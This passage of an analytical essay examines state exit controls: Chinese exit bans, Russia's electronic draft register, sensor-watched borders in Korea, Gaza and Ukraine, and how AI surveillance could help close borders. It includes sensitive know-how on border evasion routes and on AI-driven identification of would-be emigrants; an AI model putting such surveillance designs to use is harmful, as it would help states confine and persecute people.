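In the rest of China the usual tool is the exit ban. A court, the police or another authority sends a name to the border service, and the officer who scans that person's passport sees an instruction to stop them. Many people learn of their ban only then, and anyone who wants to challenge one may first have to find out who ordered it. Song (2022), in *Exit regulation in the People's Republic of China*, writes that the law lets officials stop people with valid passports on extensive grounds and punishes those who leave without authorisation. She criticises the law as too broad and inconsistent, and says that too many institutions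 can impose restrictions with too little transparency.

Activists are the best-known targets of exit bans. The police detained the artist Ai Weiwei in 2011 and kept his passport after releasing him. He protested by putting flowers in the basket of a bicycle outside his studio every morning until the authorities returned his passport in 2015 and let him travel.

Most of the recorded bans, however, concern money. A court can stop debtors from leaving until they pay, and can stop managers from leaving while their company is in a dispute. China's 2018 Supervision Law also allows bans on anyone under investigation and on people connected to the case, who can include colleagues and relatives whom nobody has accused of anything.

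### Counting the bans

No published total covers all Chinese exit bans. The largest official number, from the Supreme People's Court, is 53,000 court-ordered bans in the latest year on record, nearly all in civil cases, according to the encyclopedia entry *Exit bans in China*. That is about one for every 26,000 people. The number excludes bans that the police and other agencies impose without a court, which probably include most of the political ones.

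Reuters counted differently, by searching the court's database for records of exit bans. Table.Media's *Safeguard Defenders see rising number of exit bans* (2023) reports that Reuters found an eightfold increase in cases between 2016 and 2022. This is good evidence that exit bans increased, but not of how much, because the count also changes with the number of judgments the courts publish. Most of these cases, too, were civil, whereas European countries and the United States generally stop people from leaving only because of criminal investigations.

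Laura Harth, campaign director of the human rights group Safeguard Defenders, told Reuters (via ThePrint) that by the group's count, five new or amended laws since 2018 had brought the number of laws allowing exit bans to 15 by July 2023. According to the encyclopedia entry, the total rose from 10 to 14 between 2018 and 2022, which fits the group's count if one more law followed in 2023.

Foreigners under exit bans are easier to count because their embassies may hear of them. The Dui Hua Foundation, an American group that works on behalf of prisoners in China, estimates that 30 to 40 US citizens cannot leave the country. The true number is probably higher, since some people keep quiet in the hope of settling their case. The number of Chinese activists and relatives under political bans is much less certain, but it matters most for comparing China with East Germany or the Soviet Union.

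### Officials, teachers and AI engineers

China also controls travel through employers. Officials and managers of state companies have long had to hand their passports to their workplace and ask for them back before a trip. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that local authorities had extended this to ordinary schoolteachers and other public employees. The method is crude but easy to run, because the employer already knows the worker's job, family and holiday dates. If a worker doesn't come back, a manager has to explain why.

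The newest restrictions are meant to protect technology. *Побоюються витоку технологій*, an article on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, relays a Bloomberg report that since early 2026 China has limited foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. In September 2026, Bloomberg's sources said that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now also needed permission, even for short trips, and that the government planned to add more people over time. These claims rest on anonymous sources, but they are consistent with the government's open decision in April 2026 to block the American company Meta from buying Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese roots.

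China's new border rules came into force on 15 September 2026. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reports that the government can ban people who commit crimes abroad that endanger national security from leaving for six months to three years from the day they return. The government can also ban people from leaving if they break the rules on importing or exporting technology and this endangers industrial or technological security.

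The effect of these rules depends on the standard of proof. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), quoting the state-run China Daily, describes the technology ban as covering people *suspected* of violations, which would let officials stop an engineer without proving a violation. The internet regulator tried to calm the public by saying that the measures did not concern ordinary travellers. Miles Zheng, a Beijing resident, said he had not panicked until his social media filled with warnings about 15 September.

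East Germany refused exit permits to doctors for the same reason, but it also kept their neighbours from leaving. China can stop a few hundred engineers while leaving everyone around them free to travel abroad. It may still lose some of the people it wants to keep. Bloomberg's article suggests that ambitious specialists may now emigrate early in their careers, before they are important enough to be on a list.

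### How Russia's draft register works

On 21 September 2022, President Vladimir Putin announced a "partial mobilisation" for the war in Ukraine. Men queued for days at the road crossings into Georgia and Kazakhstan. Hundreds of thousands of people probably left Russia that autumn, though there is no reliable count that separates emigrants from ordinary travellers.

The state had few ways to stop them. An official generally had to hand a man his summons in person, which made it difficult to call up anyone who was hard to find. Meduza's *Putin dismisses talk of another mobilization as 'nonsense.'* (2026) explains that a man who received a mobilisation summons could ignore it and risk a fine of at most 3,000 roubles.

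The government has since raised the maximum fine to 30,000 roubles. More importantly, an April 2023 law created an electronic register of summonses and introduced "temporary measures" against people who don't respond. The process for a man of draft age is roughly as follows.

1. The enlistment office posts a summons in the register. Since 2026 the draft has run all year, so this can happen in any month.

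2. Seven days later the summons legally counts as served. As RuNews24, a Russian news site, explains, this holds even if the man has never logged in to the government website where he could have read it.

3. An exit ban follows from the summons. No judge has to approve it, and in the standard procedure no official has to make a separate decision about the man.

4. If he still doesn't report, he can also lose the right to drive, borrow money or register property. The measures are supposed to end once he turns up.

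The second step makes the biggest difference. In 2022 the state had to find a man before it could call him up, and he could avoid being found by sleeping at a friend's flat. Now an official can serve a summons on him without knowing where he is, and he is most likely to be stopped at the airport when he tries to leave.

The register has operated in full since March 2026, and complaints about blocked departures began that month. Meduza's *Russian men of draft age could be denied passports for foreign travel* (2026) describes a further control, proposed in Interior Ministry materials from October, that would let officials reject passport applications from men of draft age who have no military ID. This would stop some men before they could book a journey, without officials having to send them a summons.

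How the register would work in another mobilisation is less certain. The law on temporary measures does not explicitly mention mobilisation, but Meduza concludes from the register's technical specification that the authorities intend to use it for that. On 1 September 2026, Putin dismissed talk of a new mobilisation as nonsense. If one came, the first days would be the hardest for the authorities. Many of the men who fled in 2022 had not yet received a summons, so a register that bars only those already summoned would have let them leave. To stop men in that position, the government would have to post summonses in huge numbers before announcing the mobilisation, or close the border to all men of military age.

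### Errors and ways round the register

The best evidence on how the bans work comes from Idite Lesom ("Get Lost"), a project that helps Russians avoid the army. Meduza's *How to avoid military conscription and pressure to sign an army contract* says that more than 85,000 people have used it since September 2022. Between 18 and 31 August 2026, 73 men liable for the draft told the project they had tried to cross the border. The Moscow Times' Russian service reports that 50 of them got out and 23 did not.

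Nearly a third of these men failed to leave, but that rate does not apply to Russian men in general, because people contact the project when they expect trouble or have already met it. The 50 successes also do not show that a ban is easy to evade, since many of those men may not have been banned from leaving. One man flew to Yerevan with a summons to a medical examination and a valid deferment, and the register showed no ban against him.

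A traveller can find no ban in the register and still be stopped at the border. One man checked it before flying from Moscow to Yerevan and found nothing, but officers at passport control told him he could not leave. When he looked again a few minutes later, the ban was there. The border service's list may update before the public page, or the passport check itself may have led to the entry.

Another man, from Novosibirsk, learned that he had a summons only when officers stopped him at the airport. His enlistment office lifted the restrictions, but two days later border guards stopped him again because their system still showed the ban. A third man says he never received a summons.

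The mistakes can also begin at the enlistment office. A 24-year-old reservist from the Rostov region answered a summons in November 2025, and staff put a mobilisation order in his papers, but the register recorded him as absent. On 2 September 2026, officers in Krasnodar stopped him from flying abroad and handed him a written notice. The Moscow Times' Russian service describes this as the first known case of a reservist held back in this way, and Idite Lesom cautioned against concluding that all reservists now face bans. His enlistment office had made the decision itself, so officials do take part in some cases, but here they relied on the false entry.

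A Russian border officer can see an exit ban but usually has no power to correct it. By the time an enlistment office corrects a mistaken ban, the traveller has missed his flight and perhaps the start of a job. An East German who was wrongly suspected in the 1970s could at least try to explain himself to the person who suspected him.

Some men have left Russia despite an exit ban. One crossed the land border into Kazakhstan while the register showed both an exit ban and other measures against him. It is unclear whether the officer failed to check, had no working connection or saw an out-of-date list. The border is more than 7,500 kilometres long, and most of it has no passport desk. Crossing there is illegal and risky, but the ban cannot prevent it because nobody checks passports against the database.

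Belarus used to look like an easier way out, because Russians can travel there with few checks and fly on from Minsk. Of 11 men who told Idite Lesom that they had tried it, only four succeeded. This is a tiny sample, but it suggests that Belarusian officers can often see Russian exit bans. Like East Germany, Russia depends on a neighbour to stop its citizens, though sharing a list takes much less work than guarding a fence did.

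The register can keep a man in the country, but the police still have to catch him to get him to a barracks. According to Radio Svoboda, the Russian service of Radio Free Europe, human rights advocates counted about 50 detentions of draft-age men in Moscow and St Petersburg in October 2026, in metro stations, near their homes and in public offices. The advocates consider these detentions illegal. Idite Lesom advises men to avoid the metro in cities with facial-recognition cameras.

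### What a database changes

The Soviet Union required everyone to ask permission to leave and refused most of them. Exit bans reverse this by letting everyone leave except the people on a list. That is closer to international law, which allows restrictions only as exceptions, but the law also requires a restriction to be the least intrusive measure that would work. A secret ban on someone's innocent sister does not meet that requirement.

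The database works mainly at the second of the five stages of leaving, getting permission, although the traveller may not find out until the fourth. Officials can therefore stop someone without chasing or shooting them. A shooting at the Berlin Wall could embarrass East Germany around the world, but few foreign journalists will report that an officer quietly sent a man home from an airport.

A database is also cheaper to expand than a guarded border. The state must first build the registers, issue reliable identity papers and connect every crossing, which Eritrea could hardly afford. After that, adding a name costs almost nothing, while each of North Korea's new guard posts needs soldiers.

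Because database bans take little effort to impose, they also let a state choose more precisely who may leave. Russia can hold its conscripts while letting prominent opponents go, since it has often preferred to have them abroad rather than in prison. The police no longer have to treat everyone who travels as a suspect. Most citizens can still take holidays abroad and have little reason to protest on behalf of the few who cannot leave. This makes a list of bans easier to sustain than a wall, and easier to expand, since nobody outside the government can see how long the list is.

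An official with access to the register could still take a bribe to delete an entry, but an electronic change can leave a record of who made it. Where the passport gate is automatic, an airport guard can no longer let someone through by looking away.

### Second passports and people already abroad

A second citizenship may help someone whose ban is attached to one passport number. It helps less if the officer asks how the traveller entered the country, or if the system recognises people by their face or fingerprints. It is most useful after the traveller has left, because they can use their other passport if the country they left refuses to issue a new one. China has refused new passports to Uyghurs living abroad, and the Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Weaponized Passports* reports that some have turned to forged documents as a result.

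A ban also does not directly affect people who left before it was issued, unless they come back. One Russian who had lived in Indonesia for several years returned for a two-week visit and could not leave again, because the register already contained a ban on him. Cases like his give other emigrants a reason to stay away. China's new bans for crimes committed abroad may have the same effect, since they begin only when the person comes home. In both countries, people who meant to leave temporarily could end up staying abroad for good.

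Russia has begun to use databases against emigrants' property. A law that took effect in August 2026 allows the authorities to seize the assets of people abroad who evade punishment in Russia, refuse to register their property transactions and bar them from registering as sole traders. Vesti, a state news outlet, reported in October that the Justice Ministry's register of such people had 12 names, including the former oil magnate Mikhail Khodorkovsky and the political scientist Ekaterina Schulmann. The measures matter only to people who still have property or a business in Russia, but the state could easily extend them to thousands of others.

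### Pressure through relatives

A government can also use relatives at home to influence people it can no longer arrest. China's reported permit rule for the families of AI executives works like the Soviet preference for married travellers, because an executive is less likely to stay in California if a spouse and children cannot follow.

The Chinese authorities also deny passports to activists' relatives as retaliation, says Nury Turkel, a Uyghur-American lawyer and former US religious freedom commissioner, in a briefing by the Uyghur Human Rights Project. He adds that fear for relatives keeps some Uyghurs abroad from campaigning. Another contributor to the briefing asks the police to return his or her parents' passports and let the parents keep them at home. The China Project's *Xinjiang exit bans keep Uyghur 'agitators' in place, divide families* (2023) also describes bans that separate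 families.

How often this works is hard to measure because activists who fall silent seldom explain why. Officials may not have to make a threat, because someone whose mother is waiting for a passport can work out that giving a television interview might lead officials to refuse it. Databases make the pressure easier to apply because they can link an emigrant to parents, siblings and cousins when a local police officer might never have made the connection.

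Since the recent loosening of travel restrictions in Xinjiang, officials can offer permission to travel as well as withhold it. They have let some Uyghurs living abroad make restricted visits to the region, and Human Rights Watch thinks these visits are meant to show the public that life there is normal. A visitor who hopes to return, or hopes a brother will get his passport, has a strong reason not to say otherwise after leaving.

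## Borders watched by sensors and remote weapons

A ban in a database stops people only where an officer checks passports. Along the rest of the border, the state has to notice someone on open ground and reach them in time. South Korea, Israel and Ukraine have all used modern equipment to do this. None of them is totalitarian, and their barriers serve different purposes. South Korea built its fence to keep out North Korean infiltrators. Israel built its barrier around Gaza to stop attacks, although it also confines the people who live there. Only Ukraine uses its border to hold its own citizens, because it needs men of fighting age to resist the Russian invasion. All three have had to explain their failures in public, so there is unusually good evidence of what went wrong. There is much less evidence of how often the equipment worked, because nobody holds an inquiry when nothing goes wrong.

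For an electronic border to stop someone, its equipment must be working, even if somebody attacks it, and a camera or sensor must register the person. The guards or their software must then recognise the signal as a person and not a deer, and guards must arrive in time. The chance of stopping someone is the product of the chances of these four steps. Suppose the equipment works 99 percent of the time and, when working, registers 95 percent of people. Suppose also that the guards recognise 90 percent of those registered and reach 80 percent of those recognised in time. The border then stops about 68 percent of people (0.99 × 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.68). Cameras that registered everyone would raise this only to about 71 percent.

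### Four crossings in South Korea

The border between the two Koreas is 248 kilometres long. Someone walking north from South Korea first reaches the Civilian Control Line, which marks the edge of a restricted zone, and then a barbed-wire fence at the edge of the demilitarised zone. Since 2015 the fence has had sensors that are meant to alert guards to any impact. Cameras and body-heat detectors also monitor the fence and the coast.

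Four people got past this system between July 2020 and January 2022, and South Korea's Joint Chiefs of Staff investigated each case.

| Crossing | What the equipment registered | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020, man swimming north | Filmed him seven times | Guards took him for floating debris |
| November 2020, man climbing south | Nothing at the fence, though cameras saw him later | Loose screws had silenced the sensors |
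| February 2021, man swimming south | Filmed him ten times and gave two warnings | Soldiers missed eight of the sightings and both warnings |
| January 2022, man climbing north | Fence alarm, and cameras filmed him five times | Patrol found no trace of him |

Only the November 2020 crossing was mainly an equipment failure. The man, a former gymnast, pressed the fence down as he climbed over it. According to the BBC's *North Korea defectors*, this should have set off the sensors, and the military promised to check every sensor along the border.

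In the other three cases the equipment detected the person, but the soldiers failed to act. The defence reporter Yang describes the first in *Captured 7 Times on Military Surveillance Equipment During Defection to North Korea*. A taxi dropped the man near the Han River at 2:18 a.m. A sentry about 200 metres away saw its lights but neither checked nor reported them. The man squeezed past damaged bars in a drain and was in the water by 2:46. He reached North Korea at about 4 a.m., and the South Korean military learned of it eight days later from North Korean reports.

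The swimmer of February 2021 also used a drain, which was 90 centimetres wide and ran for 26 metres under the coastal fence. The unit guarding that stretch did not know the drain existed. Cameras first filmed him at 1:05 a.m., but soldiers did not recognise him as an intruder until 4:16, according to Yang's *Swimmer's Defection Spotted 10 Times but Missed 8 Times*. They took another 31 minutes to send out a report.

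### How an accurate alarm led nowhere

The January 2022 case is the clearest example of a correct alarm failing to stop a crossing. The military believes the man was the same gymnast, who had been unhappy in the South and was going back.

A camera near the Civilian Control Line first spotted the North Korean man at 12:51 p.m. on New Year's Day. Soldiers broadcast a warning and did nothing more, according to Daum's *N. Korean man redefected unnoticed although military cameras spotted him 5 times*. At 6:36 p.m. he climbed the fence and set off the alarm. Six soldiers went to the spot, looked for damage to the wire and reported nothing wrong.

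Staff then replayed the recordings but watched the wrong part, because the recorder's clock was about four minutes out. The rules required them to synchronise the equipment's clocks twice a day, and they had not done so properly. Yang's *This Man Was Able to Defect to North Korea Due to Misjudgments* adds that the head of the battalion's control room closed the matter without telling his superiors.

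At 9:17 p.m. a thermal device spotted the man inside the demilitarised zone. The battalion commander assumed he was a North Korean coming south. The officers corrected this mistake and sent troops after him too late to stop him. He was in North Korea by 10:49 p.m., more than four hours after the fence alarm. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs apologised to parliament, The Washington Times (2022) reported.

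The inquiries blamed soldiers more than machines, but the machines had made the soldiers' work harder. The Joint Chiefs said that the 2022 images were blurry and that a guard post had hidden the place where the man climbed.

The soldiers also had to deal with many false alarms, which landing birds and strong wind could set off. The Joint Chiefs studied the fence from February to June 2020 and found that each company outpost received a false alarm every four and a half minutes on average, according to Yang's *Forward Area Modernization System Still Defective*. That is 320 a day, while three or four a day had been enough to wear out Hungarian guards in the 1980s. If one person a year tried to climb an outpost's stretch of fence, the soldiers there would hear nearly 117,000 false alarms for each real one. If a patrol took 20 minutes to check each alarm, the outpost would need four or five patrols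 out at all times.

The Joint Chiefs ran this study to justify buying a new system, so they had a reason to make the old one look bad. But even a tenth of that number would be 32 false alarms a day, and soldiers who hear that many will eventually stop expecting to find anyone.

### South Korea's AI upgrade and the incidents of 2026

Software that can tell a person from a bird would help with this problem. Choi (2026) reports that the military now uses AI to analyse surveillance footage along the demilitarised zone and the coast, including in the 22nd Infantry Division, whose area the swimmer entered in 2021. Janes, a defence publisher, reports that new thermal cameras were in place by December 2024. The government's procurement agency says they have reduced the security gaps caused by false alarms, but the agency bought the cameras itself and has declined to give Janes more information about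 them.

South Korea's government is relying on this equipment to replace soldiers. It plans to cut the force at guard posts near the zone from 22,000 to 6,000 by 2040, largely because the country has fewer young people to conscript. According to Stars and Stripes (2026), the defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, said it was no longer physically possible to line the fence with hundreds of thousands of troops.

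The troops can follow someone well when they know he is there. In July 2025, they helped a North Korean civilian across the mined zone in a 20-hour operation, as Oelofse and Connor (2025) reported in *North Korean man makes rare direct land crossing to South*.

They did much worse in October 2026. On the afternoon of the 24th, a camera showed a woman in her thirties north of the Civilian Control Line near Cheorwon. 김 (2026), *30대 여성 민통선 넘어 철책 절단...CCTV로 보고도 軍 ‘20시간’ 몰랐다*, reports that two soldiers went to look for her, but she moved on while they were checking from a distance. No camera found her again that day. The next day she cut the fibre-optic sensor cable on the fence, which set off an alarm, and soldiers arrested her. She had been in the restricted zone for about 20 hours since the first sighting, but had not crossed the fence.

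The sensor cable apparently worked, since cutting it raised the alarm. But officials quoted in The Korea Times' *Woman in military custody over unauthorized entry into restricted front-line border area* (2026) suspected the woman of tampering with the sensors on both days. If they were right, the soldiers did not find her after the first damage. The defence minister and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs both admitted problems with the response.

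The Joint Chiefs objected to reports that she had "breached" the Civilian Control Line. According to 이데일리's *민간인에 GOP 철책 훼손당한 軍…"민통선 뚫렸다는 표현 부정확* (2026), they objected because the line depends on the public's cooperation and, unlike the fence, is not meant to block an enemy. East Germany's restricted zone also depended on the public, but residents there had orders to report strangers.

A month later, on 26 November, soldiers found another woman in her thirties, a North Korean defector heading north, about 200 metres short of the fence. The Korea Herald's *N. Korean defector in custody after unauthorized entry into restricted front-line border* (2026) says she had reached a village of about 500 people inside the restricted zone, where shuttle buses run for residents. Investigators did not yet know how she had got there.

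Neither woman crossed the border, so both cases were successes in that sense. The military does not appear to publish how many people it stops each year, so it is impossible to calculate the fence's escape rate or judge whether AI has made the fence more effective.

### The Gaza barrier on 7 October 2023

Israel's barrier around Gaza was about 64 kilometres (40 miles) long and 6 metres high. It had cameras, sensors, underground concrete to block tunnels, and machine guns that soldiers fired by remote control. PBS reports that Israel finished a billion-dollar upgrade in 2021 and that officials called the barrier "the Iron Wall".

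On the morning of 7 October 2023, more than a thousand fighters from Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, broke through the barrier between Gaza and Israel. They and those who followed killed about 1,200 people and took around 250 hostages. The Times of Israel's *Troops recount rockets forced them to hide, blinding the IDF* describes how the attackers used drones and sniper fire to disable communication towers, surveillance centres, cameras and remote guns while rocket fire forced soldiers to take cover. Globes' *Israel's defense undone by reliance on technology* reports that three observation balloons that should have provided a second view had been out of service for weeks.

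The Israeli military's inquiry found that the division guarding Gaza was effectively defeated for several hours and that its superiors did not realise this at the time, JNS reports. The attack had cut off much of the information commanders needed to see how bad things were, whereas commanders in South Korea had received correct information and misread it.

So many parts of the barrier failed together because they depended on the same links. If ten gun towers each broke down one night in ten, for unrelated reasons, all ten would be out on the same night only once in ten billion nights. But if all ten send their pictures and receive their commands through one mast, an attacker who destroys the mast disables all of them. Ordinary guard posts are less vulnerable to this, since a soldier who loses his radio can still see and shoot.

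Confidence in the barrier had also led the military to station fewer troops on the border, according to Ynetnews's summary of the inquiry. Some of that confidence was reasonable. After a war with Hamas in May 2021, the military concluded that the underground barrier had reduced infiltration to a minimum, according to DW. Hamas responded by planning an attack above ground, which the military had not prepared for. "We did not even imagine such a scenario," an official told journalists, as quoted in Sasipornkarn's *Israeli military admits failure to anticipate Hamas attack* (2025).

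This case is evidence of what a foreign army, an armed rebellion or a mutiny among the guards could do to a border that relies on remote control. It is much weaker evidence of how well such a border would stop a family trying to leave, because a family has no rockets or armed drones.

Sabotage can also be hidden in the equipment's software. In November 2020 a South Korean member of parliament, Ha Tae-kyung, said that military inspectors had found malicious code in the country's coastal surveillance equipment. Yang's *GOP and Coastal Border Security Systems Were Both Inadequate* reports his claim that a Chinese company had planted it to steal military secrets. There is no sign that the code disabled any equipment. But a country that buys its border equipment abroad has to trust the supplier, and few poor dictatorships could build their own.

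### Ukraine's ban on men leaving

Ukraine barred men aged 18 to 60 from leaving when Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022, with exemptions for reasons such as health and family circumstances. In late August 2025 it began letting men aged 18 to 22 leave. Women can generally travel. The ban is much narrower than North Korea's and has a reason that other governments recognise, but the men who want to leave face much the same practical problem of crossing a watched border.

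Ukraine's border service uses video surveillance and drones and has added border posts, NikVesti reports. The service writes a report on each illegal crossing or attempt it records. *Fewer attempts to illegally cross the border in Ukraine* gives the totals, which the data company Opendatabot analysed.

| Period | Reports | Monthly average |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2,413 | about 200 |
| 2025 | 24,616 | about 2,050 |
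| First half of 2026 | 7,523 | about 1,250 |

The number peaked in 2024. In the first half of 2026, 38 percent of the reports of illegal crossings came from Chernivtsi region, which borders Romania and Moldova, and 29 percent from mountainous Zakarpattia, according to Korabelov.info's *7,500 protocols for illegal border crossings in six months* (2026). Some men tried to leave through Belarus, Russia's ally. Border guards detained 1,400 people on that border in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Border guards detained 1,400 people attempting illegal crossing into Belarus in 2025*.

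*Illegal border crossing attempts have decreased compared with previous years* reports that, according to the border service, attempts were high until August 2025 and have fallen since. The rule changed that month, so part of the fall is probably due to younger men no longer having to sneak out. Better surveillance may have discouraged others. The official figures don't distinguish between these two causes, and they leave out men who crossed unnoticed.

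Estimates of how many got out are scarcer. The BBC reported in November 2023 that nearly 20,000 men had crossed illegally into neighbouring countries between February 2022 and August 2023, while Ukraine had caught about 21,000 others. By these figures, just under half of the attempts succeeded, even though Ukraine had drones and cameras. That is roughly ten times the rate the East German army found on its border with West Germany. Ukraine has since strengthened its controls, so its rate may have fallen.

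### Smugglers, false papers and the Tisza

Many of these men paid for help. Bukvy's *More men trying to cross border illegally* quotes prices of $3,000 to $20,000 and mentions a group of 47 men stopped by guards, a record at the time. Ukrinform's *Ukraine’s border guards curb draft evasion routes, bust 80 smuggling rings* (2026) reports that the border service uncovered 520 smuggling groups in 2025 and another 80 in the first three months of 2026. The service detained 2,900 people in those three months, 38 percent fewer than a year earlier. According to UNHCR (2026), citizens of neighbouring countries helped some of the groups.

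Other men tried to leave through an official crossing. In January 2026 one had arranged a fake marriage to qualify for an exemption, and in March guards found forged documents, according to UNHCR's monthly summaries. Officials have also sold help. In August 2023 President Volodymyr Zelensky dismissed all the regional heads of military recruitment after inspectors found cases of illicit enrichment and of officials smuggling conscripts abroad. Drones over the mountains cannot stop a man who shows a genuine certificate that he bought from a doctor or recruitment officer. The state would have to check the exemption itself, for instance against hospital and family records.

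Men who go on foot often choose rivers and mountains. The Tisza, which forms part of Ukraine's border with Romania and Hungary, has a fast current and a dangerous riverbed. By mid-2025 about 50 men had died there trying to leave, according to 112.ua's *The State Border Guard Service of Ukraine reported the bodies of how*. In January 2026 rescue teams had to go into the mountains after some failed crossings, and in February another man died in the Dnister.

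The border service's spokesperson says that desperate men pick the most dangerous places. They presumably avoid the easier places because those have more guards and cameras. Surveillance can therefore cause deaths even where nobody shoots, by pushing people onto more dangerous routes. The count of 50 deaths is probably too low, because a fast river can carry a body into another country or hide it for good.

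### Which border weapons fire by themselves

Weapons that go off without a human decision have guarded borders for decades. A landmine explodes when someone steps on it, and East Germany's SM-70s fired when someone touched a wire. The demilitarised zone in Korea still has mines on both sides. None of these weapons can distinguish an escapee from a guard, and East Germany's mines injured many of its own soldiers.

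Less is certain about guns that use cameras and software. New Lines Magazine describes the machine guns on the Gaza barrier as automated, but PBS and Globes call them remote-controlled, which means a soldier in a control room decided when to shoot. South Korea installed unmanned towers with sensors and machine guns around 2010, according to StrategyPage's *Korea* (2026). Accounts differ on whether its best-known sentry gun, the Samsung SGR-A1, can fire on its own. No camera-guided gun on either border has been publicly confirmed to have shot a person without a human decision.

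It is easy to connect a motion detector to a trigger but harder to decide what the gun should shoot at. On the South Korean border fence in 2020, a gun that fired at every alarm would have fired 320 times a day at each outpost, mostly at birds and moving wire. Better software could limit the gun to shooting at people, but it would still have to recognise patrols, villagers with permits and lost soldiers. Even an experienced officer could not tell in January 2022 whether the man on his screen was entering or leaving South Korea.

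A government that does not care whom it kills has an easier task. An automated gun used to enforce North Korea's shoot-on-sight order would only have to recognise the soldiers and workers allowed in the border zone.

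## Could AI close a border completely?

A remotely fired gun threatens only the people who reach the border, and closed states have usually stopped most people long before that. AI could help a government stop people at every stage of leaving, from the first plans at home to the search for refuge abroad. It would probably let the government keep almost everyone from getting across, with far fewer guards than North Korea uses. Closing the border completely would be much harder, because the state would have to trust everyone who runs the machines, stop sending people abroad, and persuade other countries to hand escapees back.

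### Finding people who plan to leave

East Germany's secret police depended heavily on informers because they never had enough staff to read everyone's letters or listen to everyone's calls. AI removes much of that limit. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six surveillance, policing and military systems, including the police platform in Xinjiang, and describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of watching people on a large scale.

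In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could identify people from anonymised posts. They chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their own LinkedIn pages. The researchers summarised each person's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and told the agent to work out who the person was by searching the web. The agent correctly named 226 of them (67 percent), and nine in ten of the names it offered were right. Each search cost $1 to $4, so checking a million accounts would cost at most $4 million. These users had not tried to hide, and people who do would be harder to identify. But police with phone and bank records would have much more information than the open web provides.

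Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, forecasts in *The Adolescence of Technology* that sufficiently powerful AI could read all the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with a government, including people who have never said so. But a plan to escape may leave very little to read, since a couple can agree on it in their kitchen. Software would then have to guess from indirect signs, such as a relative abroad or an unusual purchase. Most of the people it flagged would not be planning to escape, because few people are.

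Suppose 10,000 people in a country of 16 million, about the size of East Germany, are planning to flee. A system catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else.

| | Planning to flee | Not planning to flee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 159,900 | 168,900 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 15,830,100 | 15,831,100 |
| Total | 10,000 | 15,990,000 | 16,000,000 |

Only about one flagged person in 19 is planning to leave. The system is unlikely to flag any one innocent person, but most of the people it flags are innocent because there are about 1,600 innocent people for every planner. Lermen and colleagues warn of the same problem in their own work, where most guesses will be wrong if few of the people searched for are there to be found. For half of the flagged people to be planners, the system could flag only about one innocent person in 1,800.

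A government answerable to courts could hardly restrict 159,900 innocent people to stop 9,000. A ruler indifferent to injustice would consider only how much the mistakes hurt him, which may be little. He can refuse all 168,900 people passports and permits for the border region without imprisoning anyone, and most of them will go on working as before. This would restrict about 1 percent of the population and hamper nine in ten of the people who meant to leave. The police in Xinjiang accepted a similar trade-off when they investigated people for lawful acts such as having travelled abroad.

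A wrongly flagged person also can't count on an official to notice the mistake. Sania and colleagues found that human checks on these systems could become worthless because the people using them did not follow the rules.

Mistakes would do even this ruler some harm. If they were spread evenly, he would be restricting 1 percent of his loyal engineers and army officers, and some people who had never thought of leaving might start to consider it. He would also have missed 1,000 people who were planning to leave.

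### Deciding whom to trust with a passport

AI could make permission to leave harder to get by fraud. Overworked officials can miss a false statement, but software could compare every application with hospital, marriage and employment records in seconds. It might catch the fake marriages and bought medical certificates that Ukrainian men have used to leave, unless someone has also bribed a doctor to falsify the hospital record.

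Predicting who will come back is harder. The KGB knew Nureyev was a risk, but he decided to stay in Paris only when his managers tried to send him home. No analysis of his file in Leningrad could have predicted that decision with confidence.

A state could reduce this risk by sending fewer people abroad. Its officials could negotiate by video, and driverless lorries could carry its exports. But a government that wants embassies, spies, foreign earnings or soldiers in an ally's war has to let some people out. Better predictions of who will defect would reduce defections but not eliminate them.

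### Watching the journey to the border

AI would probably help a government most by catching people on their way to the border. In the East German army's study, four out of five people who tried to escape got no further than the restricted zone, where the police arrested them with help from villagers who reported strangers. People travelling to a border have to use roads, stations and tickets, which can all produce records.

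At least one person has tried to sell or plan a system of this kind. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a ChatGPT user, probably connected to a Chinese government entity, who wanted help writing a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The tool would compare transport bookings with police records and warn officials when "high-risk" people were travelling. The proposal did not define the term. OpenAI banned the user but could not establish whether any agency had used such a tool. The same comparison would work for people travelling towards a border.

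Cameras can monitor people who travel without booking anything. China has more than 600 million of them, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026), far more than police officers could watch. Software can monitor the footage instead, but the ACLU of San Diego, a civil liberties group, says older programs could detect only a narrow set of objects and often performed badly. It says the advances behind language models are now producing better programs.

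The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has estimated that it would cost about $30 billion a year, or $300 per camera, for AI to look at one picture every ten seconds from each of the 100 million surveillance cameras in the United States. He expects the price to fall tenfold every year. Even at $300 per camera, watching a border region with 10,000 cameras would cost about $3 million a year. This leaves out the cameras, their power and the police who make the arrests, but the cost of watching would no longer be much of an obstacle.

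Schneier on Security compares such systems to speed cameras that could enforce any rule and punish the offender immediately. In a restricted zone, a barrier could stay shut and a ticket machine could block a sale. The government would need fewer informers, and nobody could persuade a suspicious librarian not to report them.

People who live near the border would remain a problem, as they were in East Germany. Cameras would identify them as allowed to be there. Software might detect when one of them behaved unusually, but it would also flag many innocent residents. The government could instead move everyone out of the area, as Stalin did.

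### Guarding the line itself

At the border, AI could distinguish people from birds and wind, and a drone could reach someone faster than a patrol. In the earlier illustration, an electronic border stopped 68 percent of people trying to cross. If AI and drones raised the guards' chances of recognising someone and of arriving in time to 99 percent each, the border would stop 92 percent. About one person in 13 would still get through, mainly because no sensor had detected them.

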